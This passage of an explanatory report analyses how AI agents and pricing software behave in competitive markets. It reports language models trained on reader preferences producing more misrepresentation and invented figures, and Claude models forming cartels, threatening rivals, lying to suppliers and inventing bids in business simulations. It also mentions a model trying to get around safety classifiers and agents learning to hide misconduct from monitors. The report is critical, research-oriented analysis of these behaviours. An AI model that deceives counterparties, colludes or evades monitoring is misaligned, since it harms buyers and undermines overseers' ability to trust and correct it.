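| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
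| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

"Disinformation" here means any number that doesn't appear in the source. One post, for example, raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A false statement without a number doesn't count. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist language includes phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which can be divisive but aren't necessarily dishonest.

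### Small numbers behind large percentages

With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If training had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about three times in ten. With text feedback, the count of invented figures in Qwen's posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

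El and Zou ran GPT-4o's checks three times and reported how much the results varied. This shows how consistent the checker is, but not how much the results would change if the models wrote new messages. A repeat of the experiment with a different audience gives some idea of that change. The untrained Llama model invented figures in 7.78 percent of posts in the main experiment and 5.86 percent in the repeat. The change of audience can't explain this gap, because the untrained model had learned nothing from either audience and its prompt didn't describe one.

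In the one result that went the other way, Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent with text feedback, but the untrained model scored almost that low in the repeat. Training may have made Llama more careful, or the untrained model's first score may have been high by chance. The result for Llama's populist language is uncertain for the same reason, since the two untrained scores differed from each other by more than the trained score differed from the first.

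The checker, GPT-4o, is another source of uncertainty. People labeled 20 messages for each problem. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four of the problems, but on only 16 for unsafe encouragement. A test this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would be a serious error when GPT-4o flags only one or two messages in a hundred.

### More success with a different audience, but less harm

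When El and Zou repeated the experiment, they described each reader only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training on these readers' choices made the models more persuasive in all three tasks, often by a larger margin than in the main experiment. The effects on harmful content were weaker and more mixed. The table averages the relative changes across both models and both training methods.

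| Problem | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Misrepresentation and populist language increased for every combination of model, training method and audience. That consistency is better evidence than any single percentage and suggests that training had a real, if small, effect on these two problems. For the other three problems, the effect depended on the audience.

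The results don't show a fixed trade-off between success and honesty. With the first audience, rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches by more than half but barely improved their win rate. With the second audience and text feedback, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.75 percentage points, while misrepresentation rose only from 1.17 to 1.24 percent.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning produced the larger sales gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

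### The pitches that people preferred

El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's writing. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to two groups of 19 people. Each pair had one pitch by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to its result with simulated readers.

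The 925 choices were not independent, because each pair received up to 19 judgments and each person judged many pairs. The result is therefore less conclusive than the reported significance suggests, but it is still decent evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people.

At the measured rate of 2.60 percent, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would contain a misrepresentation. Something else must explain most of the preference for its pitches, so the result isn't evidence that people prefer deceptive ones.

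In the simulated contests, text feedback raised the share of misleading Llama pitches by 0.32 percentage points. Even if all those extra pitches won every comparison instead of half, they would add only 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.93. Here too, the misrepresentation that GPT-4o detected was therefore mostly a by-product of more persuasive writing, and the model could have kept nearly all its advantage without misrepresenting anything in that way. Vaguer exaggeration, such as praise for "high-quality materials", might have contributed more.

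### Rivalry or approval

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, although their training involved very little of it. Readers compared two drafts from the same model, whose prompt didn't mention a rival. The model never saw a competitor's pitch and learned only which of its own drafts readers preferred.

If each reader had instead scored every draft separately, and the researchers had kept the one with the higher score, the training data would probably have been much the same. The contest matters only if seeing two drafts side by side changes what readers like, and the experiment did not test whether it does.

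A simple calculation shows how false claims could spread through this kind of training without a rival. Let p be the share of drafts that contain a false claim, and let w be the probability that such a draft beats an honest one. The share of winning drafts with a false claim is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

If p is 1 percent and w is 0.6, the share among winners is 1.2 percent. If the model learned to match the winners' share exactly in each round, the share would reach 5.9 percent after ten rounds. The result depends on the readers' taste, and the formula has no term for a rival's strategy. If readers could check the claims and w fell to 0.4, the first round would reduce the share to 0.8 percent.

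The readers in the experiment saw the pitches but not the original product descriptions, so they couldn't check the pitches for accuracy. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented information. A contest judged by well-informed readers might therefore make a model more honest.

The simulated customers also had to buy one of the two products. Real customers can choose not to buy, so even a seller with no competitors has a reason to write persuasive pitches. Competition may strengthen that reason, but showing this would require varying the number of sellers.

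In El and Zou's experiment, each model trained for one round and no opponent adapted to it, so the experiment didn't test the "race to the bottom" they warn of. Testing for a race would require two sellers that repeatedly retrain on the results of their contests with each other, and a lone seller that retrains equally often on readers' scores. If misrepresentation grew faster with two sellers, rivalry would be responsible for the difference. Without that comparison, the experiment is evidence about training models to please an audience, which firms may do because they compete.

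### What Anthropic removed from Opus 4.8

There is also evidence from a large commercial model. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that this training had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty.

The card's claim about the result is narrower than Anderson's statement that the behaviors disappeared. It covers only the solo test, Vending-Bench 2, where cartels are impossible. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct in that test.

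Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, and in one of them it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. Cartels and threats, two of the four behaviors on Anderson's list of misconduct, therefore persisted. The other two are lies and unpaid refunds.

Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, but Andon Labs thinks this was usually to avoid the consequences. In one run, it rejected a cartel because the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had given ethics and integrity as its reasons for refusing. If Andon Labs is right, Opus 4.8 might collude more readily where it expected no punishment.

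### The cost of the change

Opus 4.8 was worse at business than Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that it fell for scams more easily and negotiated less well with other agents. According to Andon Labs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

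The missing training can't account for the whole difference between the original scores of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and kept charging more than its competitors after sales had stopped. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its context more quickly, so it had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often. When Andon Labs lowered the setting, Opus 4.8 did much better but still trailed Opus 4.7.

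Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an agent reads while working. Removing the training against hostile agents could have contributed to this, though Anthropic's explanation of the change mentions only scams and negotiation.

The skills that Anthropic wants to restore are legitimate ones that a buyer needs, such as recognizing a fraudulent wholesaler and pushing back on a bad price, and neither requires lying. GPT-6 Astra scored high and was honest, but its result doesn't show which training would produce both. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business ability while keeping the model's behavior ethical.

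### Misconduct that returned in later models

Fable 5 came about two weeks after Opus 4.8, and some of the misconduct returned. Andon Labs describes how the model formed cartels, lied to a supplier, and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices.

The behavior's return is hard to interpret without knowing whether Fable 5 had the training that Anthropic removed from Opus 4.8. If it did, the sequence fits Anthropic's explanation. If it didn't, other parts of training can produce the same behavior.

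Fable 5's misconduct didn't make it especially profitable. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting in the solo test and finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena. The difference in earnings between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 therefore can't be read as money lost by being honest.

A good result on a broad audit evidently doesn't guarantee good conduct in a business contest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, released in July, calls the model the company's most aligned so far on its automated behavioral audit. Yet Opus 5 invented supplier bids in Vending-Bench, as TechRepublic reports, and took part in cartels in all six of its Arena games.

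### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect its models' behavior, so it may have stronger internal evidence than a comparison of two models that also differed in other ways. But its explanation doesn't describe the tests that linked this training to dishonesty.

Even if the link is real, rivalry may not explain it. The two kinds of training probably taught different things. Business training may have rewarded profit however the model earned it, which could encourage lying even without competitors. Training against hostile agents may have taught the model to expect bad faith, and so to treat honest suppliers and customers as opponents.

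A cleaner test would take copies of one partly trained model and give them business training, robustness training, both, or neither. Researchers would then run all four versions many times in the solo test and in the Arena, with the same reasoning setting and the same opponents. If business training alone produced the lies, the reward for profit would explain them. If the lies appeared only after training against hostile agents, the evidence that competition caused them would be much stronger, although the opponents' dishonesty might matter more than their rivalry.

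### Whether dishonesty carries over from a game

A model that learns to bluff in a game may stay honest elsewhere, but the concern is that it may learn a more general habit. El and Zou cite work by Betley and others in which models trained on narrow, unsafe datasets began to behave harmfully outside that training. But El and Zou tested their own models only on new examples of the training tasks, so their results don't show whether a model trained to write sales pitches becomes less truthful about anything else.

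Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. This improvement is what one would expect if the discarded training had spread dishonesty beyond business, but the evidence is weak because Opus 4.8 also had other new training that could have had the same effect.

Self-play would be a more demanding test than El and Zou's method, because both sides would learn. In a negotiation between two copies of a model, each copy has reason both to mislead the other and to detect lies. As in the earlier payoff table, lies should become less profitable as the listener grows suspicious. Training might make the model more deceptive, harder to deceive, or both. It might also make the model distrust honest people, which would be a problem even if the model never lied to them.

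Self-play doesn't always teach hostile strategies. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, a small model trained against itself learned to charge a fixed markup and never learned to punish a rival. But language games such as negotiation or bluffing allow many more strategies than setting a price, so this result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from them.

Anderson expects competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. He also expects problems when training rewards each agent for its apparent contribution to a shared task, because agents could gain by claiming credit for others' work or hiding their own methods. Adding a language model to penalize visible misconduct might only teach the agents to hide it better if the misconduct still earns a high reward. The incentives behind these forecasts are plausible, but experiments are needed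 to show how strongly models respond to them.

Researchers could separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of practicing deception by training three copies of a model. The first would play a bluffing game against another copy that was also learning, and the second would play it against a fixed opponent. The third would write the same false statements for a script, with no opponent and no reward for winning. All three would then do tasks without an opponent, such as summarizing a document or reporting whether a program works.

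If all three became equally dishonest, practice at making false statements would be enough to explain it. If only the first two did, the reward for beating an opponent would matter, and any difference between those two would measure the effect of an adapting rival. If none did, the model would have learned to bluff only within the game.

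## Pricing software and trading algorithms in real markets

Researchers who simulate a market know which program each seller uses and can rerun the market with one program removed. Real sellers rarely reveal how they set their prices. German fuel stations are the closest thing to a single-agent control outside the laboratory, because some have a local rival and others don't.

### Finding the stations that used software

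Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change to a government agency in real time. Drivers can use the data to find the cheapest station nearby, and rival stations' software can use it too. According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price records to study how the software affected margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.

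No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how prices behaved. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, list the signs they looked for in an article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
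- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each sign, the researchers found the week in which a station's behavior changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. The method could have picked out other dates, so the match with the software's release suggests that it detected actual adoption.

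Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways. A talented manager, for instance, might both adopt new tools and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brands sometimes help their stations pay for new technology, and a brand's decision shouldn't depend on the talent of one local manager. With this correction, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent.

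The estimates changed between the 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues and the final results that Clark and Ershov summarize, as the table shows.

| | 2021 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations that met the test | about 30% | about 20% |
| Rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every local station adopted | about 38% | almost 40% |

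A summary by the marketing research institute MSI (2024) of a 2024 talk by Ershov gives the last figure as 30 percent. The direction of the effect is the same across versions, but its exact size is less certain than any single version suggests.

### Stations with and without a rival

The software raised margins only at stations that had competition. In the draft, the average margin of adopters with no competitor in their postal code did not change significantly, and their highest prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that margins rose because the software predicted demand better, since better predictions should also help a station with no rivals.

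In markets with two stations, average margins and prices didn't change when only one station adopted pricing software. When both did, margins were 3.2 cents per liter higher than in markets where neither had, and prices were 4 cents higher, which adds two euros to the cost of filling a 50-liter tank. In the paper's final version, margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all the stations adopted the software.

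The draft also reports that once both stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the other. A station gains little by undercutting a rival that matches every cut at once.

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. At roughly one price change an hour, a program has fewer than 9,000 learning periods in a year, about a hundredth of the number the simulated Q-learning programs needed. Commercial programs start by training on past data, which may explain how they could learn so much faster. But margins would also have risen late if managers took months to trust the software,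 or if its developers changed it during the year.

The software probably did learn, although its vendors reveal little about how it works. Promotional materials describe programs that train on past prices, sales and costs, choose prices to raise profit, and use the resulting sales data in the next decision, according to Clark and Ershov. Clark and Ershov expect many of these programs to use reinforcement learning. The vendors say that most customers let the software run without human intervention.

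### Doubts about the German evidence

The main weakness is that nobody observed adoption directly. Random mislabeling of stations would mostly have made the measured effect too small, but errors linked to competition would be more serious. Suppose one station buys software and starts changing its price ten times a day. A manager across the street who tries to keep up will also make more changes and respond faster, so the test could count both stations as adopters. Some markets labeled as having two adopters might therefore have only one, competing with a human who sets prices by hand. The signs based on oil prices and weather are less prone to this error, but a station could meet the test without them.

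The evidence on price cuts has a related flaw. Fast responses to rivals were one of the signs used to identify adopters, so adopters would be expected to respond quickly to cuts. Their response to price rises didn't change, which is more informative because the way they were identified doesn't explain it.

The correction based on brands works only if a brand's decision affected margins through the software alone. A brand that changed its whole pricing policy in 2017 could have raised margins at many stations at once, and the change might also have looked like software adoption.

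Even if the software caused the higher margins, the programs may not have learned to punish each other. Two stations with a fixed rule to match any price cut would produce much the same pattern. The data also don't show whether neighboring stations used the same vendor. If they did, the vendor's program could have used data from both to coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov compare this arrangement to a hub-and-spoke cartel, in which competitors coordinate through a third party.

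The German study is still the best field evidence that competing programs learned to keep prices high. The difference between stations with and without rivals is hard to explain if competition played no part. The study is weaker evidence that the programs learned to punish price cuts, since researchers couldn't make one station cut its price and watch how the other responded.

### Repricing rules on Amazon

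Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which change a product's price automatically when a rival's price changes. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that these tools lowered prices at first. Sellers that started using one cut their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

The companies that sell the tools then developed resetting, a way to stop the price wars. Suppose that two sellers keep undercutting each other by one cent until the price reaches $10, the lowest either will accept. One seller's tool then raises its price to $20. The other tool, still following its rule, moves up to $19.99, and the prices slowly start to fall again. The second seller never agreed to raise its price, but its rule to stay one cent below its rival follows increases as well as cuts.

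In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. A market price of $100 that fell by 9.67 percent and then rose by 11.4 percent would end up at $100.63. This is only an illustration, because Musolff estimated the two effects in different sets of markets, but it suggests that resetting can cancel all that buyers gain from repricing tools.

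Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a full cycle will equal the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool, so the prediction describes what could happen if resetting spreads.

These tools followed fixed rules. Any learning was done by their designers at the software companies, who noticed that undercutting hurt their customers and wrote a better rule. Programs that learn for themselves might affect prices differently. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, use Amazon data and conclude that learning algorithms can settle on lower prices when shoppers find it hard to search.

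### Fast sellers and slow sellers

Sellers can also reach high prices when one changes its prices faster than the other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers can update their prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. The paper then models firms that each choose a rule for setting their price based on their rivals' prices. Even without collusion, simple rules like these can raise prices and lead sellers to charge different amounts.

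Under the demand formula from the pricing simulations, for example, two firms that set their prices at the same time each charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. Suppose instead that one firm is slow and keeps its price for the whole period, while the other is fast and always charges the most profitable price in response. A lower price from the slow firm would make the fast firm cut its own, so a slow firm that anticipates this does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast firm then charges 1.54.

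| | Slow firm | Fast firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| Profit per period | 0.237 | 0.295 |

Both firms earn more than before, and buyers pay more at either one. The fast firm's rule only maximizes its current profit and doesn't punish anyone, so auditors looking for enforcement would find none. Neither firm's software has to learn for this to happen.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, argues that the features behind this effect are already widely used, including at Amazon and Walmart.com. If that is right, a search for collusion will miss some of the harm pricing software does to buyers.

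### The $23 million book

Fixed rules that react to each other can also produce absurd prices. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen watched one case happen and described it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91.

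Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 percent. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in about 51 days.

Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath seems to have wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a markup to cover the cost. Either rule would have produced a constant price against a rival whose price was constant. Prices spiraled upward only because the two rules reacted to each other and the product of their multipliers was greater than 1. If bordeebook had used a multiplier below about 1.0017,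 prices would have fallen.

The price peaked on April 18. The next day, profnath charged $106.23, and bordeebook soon charged $134.97, again 1.27 times as much.

The case shows that two programs can drive each other to extreme prices without any learning. It is escalation only in a loose sense, since neither seller was trying to hurt the other and buyers could still get a used copy. Even so, testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

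### The Flash Crash

The same kind of feedback did much more damage on May 6, 2010, when US stock prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The federal securities and futures regulators investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their report's summary.

At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the company, which combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

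High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They usually hold only small positions for a short time, so they soon started selling too. Their selling increased the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. For every 10,000 contracts that the fast traders traded among themselves in a minute, the program was set to sell 900 more, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

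Between 2:41 and 2:45, the E-mini's price fell by about 3 percent. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after.

Trading in individual stocks also broke down as many firms' systems shut down or withdrew their offers to buy. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

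*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records of every E-mini trade over four days and concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. These traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to buy or sell the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it moved. In a calm market, such trades speed up price changes slightly. On May 6, the day of the crash, they used up the few remaining offers to buy while the price was already falling.

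The fund's program followed a fixed rule, and neither account depends on the other programs having learned. Competition for speed contributed to the crash, because each fast trader gained by selling before the others. But the large sale would have pushed prices down in any market, so competition explains the severity of the crash better than its start.

### The RealPage case

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns a different kind of coordination. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, they alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, limited rent decreases and otherwise aligned prices. They also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings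 where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

None of this requires separate programs to learn from each other's behavior. A single vendor could raise rents by pooling its customers' data and giving them all similar advice, even if its formula never changed. So the case is poor evidence about the independent learners in the pricing simulations.

RealPage agreed to settle the federal case in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it didn't have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

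- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices.

The court had approved the settlement by May 18, 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft tells landlords that they can carry on mostly as before.

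Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 15 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants that settled deny wrongdoing. The court hasn't decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, so the settlements don't establish that the software broke the law.

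### What the software did to rents

There is economic evidence of both benefits and harms from pricing software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on rents, occupancy and software use from 2005 to 2019. They found that landlords that used pricing software responded more to market conditions, charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries.

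To look for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters respond to prices, then tested whether rents better matched those of competing landlords or of landlords that maximize their joint profit. Joint profit fit better among users of the same software. In their presentation of the work, they add that it did not fit better across users of different software, which suggests that shared software is the cause. If separate programs had learned to collude simply by meeting in the market, one would expect coordination across vendors too.

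The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper, dated February 18, 2026, estimates that coordination added $25 to the monthly rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. The slides, from the same month, give $53, which would be about $2.7 billion a year. They also warn that the results are "not forensic evidence" of collusion or price fixing.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to separate the effect of coordination from the benefits of more responsive prices. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports the estimated cost as $70 a month in buildings that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in 2023.

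Higher rents might not require coordination. A landlord that learns from its competitors' data that demand is strong may raise its rent independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that shared information can change prices even when every landlord maximizes only its own profit. A ban on sharing current data would address either cause, but a court deciding whether landlords colluded needs to know which one raised rents.

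### What competition law covers

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Charging similar prices does not alone violate it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) explains that courts also look for "plus factors", such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Deliberately choosing less accurate software because competitors use the same product might be a plus factor, but two firms each buying the most profitable program they could find would not be.

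European Union law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices", which include coordination looser than a contract. But since the *Suiker Unie* judgment of 1975, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software wouldn't violate the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if the result is tacit collusion.

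Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, considered changes to this approach in 2018. It suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, firms accused of anticompetitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to it. It also suggested that the law might cover outside developers who supply the expertise behind a collusive program.

Some US states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. It bans using such a method as part of a conspiracy, and bans anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

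New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only housing. It bars landlords from setting rents using recommendations from software that pools data from several owners. RealPage challenged the law in federal court on free-speech grounds. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on some rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

These laws address the conduct alleged against RealPage. If two shops bought different programs, and each program learned only from public prices and its own shop's sales, neither the California nor the New York law would clearly apply, even if both programs learned to punish price cuts.

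### Why independent collusion is hard to see

Lee calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice "substantial", which seems fair. But a higher price can come from a fixed rule, a faster update or shared data. The German fuel stations are the only field case here in which separate sellers' programs probably learned to keep prices high, though nobody has seen the software.

A lack of known cases is weak evidence that collusion between learning algorithms is rare. Investigators usually find a cartel through messages, meetings or a member who confesses. Programs that learn separately leave no messages, and their owners may not know that their profits depend partly on how rivals respond to price cuts. A firm that sees its margins improve after buying software has little reason to investigate.

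To study pricing software in real markets, researchers need detailed records of prices and costs, but few sellers publish every price change as German fuel stations do. Researchers also need to know when each seller adopted its software. If all the sellers in a market adopt at about the same time, there may be no similar market left for comparison. Researchers also can't order a firm to cut its price for one day to see whether its rivals retaliate, so they have to study cuts that firms chose to make. Firms often make these cuts because demand or costs have changed, and those changes give rivals their own reasons to cut prices.

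Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey which pricing programs fuel stations use. Such a survey would give researchers actual adoption dates instead of inferred ones and show whether margins rose only where neighboring stations had bought the same program.

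## Predicting and preventing the behaviors before deployment

A survey of fuel stations could only measure harm that pricing software had already done. Developers can look for unsafe behavior before release by testing an agent against rivals, and regulators or marketplaces can set rules that make misconduct unprofitable. Researchers have tried versions of both, but seldom with agents that had time to learn to get around the rules.

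### Trial runs with rivals

Companies that release AI models usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In August 2026, Anderson found that these cards included almost no tests with several agents. The exceptions were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5.

In the Opus 5 tests, copies of the model work together on one task and face no rivals. Anthropic reports that in one test, ten copies searching the web for obscure facts scored 93.6 percent, 3.1 percentage points above the best single-copy result. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists Anthropic's multi-agent tests under capabilities. Anthropic published its trials with competing sellers and conflicting goals separately.

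Testing one agent alone is a poor substitute for testing agents together. Anderson cites work by Shen and others in which organizations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did by itself. Anthropic found a similar gap in judgment when it divided the facts needed for a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, but for most models, groups were right in only 17 to 36 percent of discussions. Those agents weren't competing, so the result shows only that an agent that performs well alone may not perform well in a group.

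The choice of rivals also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a repeated pricing market with agents based on the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent "patient" by telling it to maximize profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
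| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A developer who tested the patient agent only against the Q-learner that had stopped learning would see almost competitive prices, but two copies of the patient agent charged 22 percent above the competitive level.

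Melting Pot, a set of test games from Google DeepMind, addresses part of this problem. Researchers train agents in a game, then test them among agents they never met in training. This can expose a policy that works only with familiar partners. But the designers still have to devise the unfamiliar agents. The score is also the average reward of the agents under test, so a profitable cartel would raise it. Researchers therefore need to measure misconduct separately.

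A company also can't test its agent against every agent it will meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organization controls, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can test the first kind of system in full, but on the open internet it may not know which agents its own will compete against. Reid and colleagues also list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in current methods.

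### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that n clean runs leave open, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without the behavior | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
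| 20 | 14% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

GPT-5.5 joined no cartels in the five Arena games of June 2026, but its true rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Andon Labs did see it take part in price cartels in other Arena games. Similarly, Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, but its true rate could be as low as 61 percent.

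Small samples are unlikely to reveal rare behavior. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use and found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a developer would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one event.

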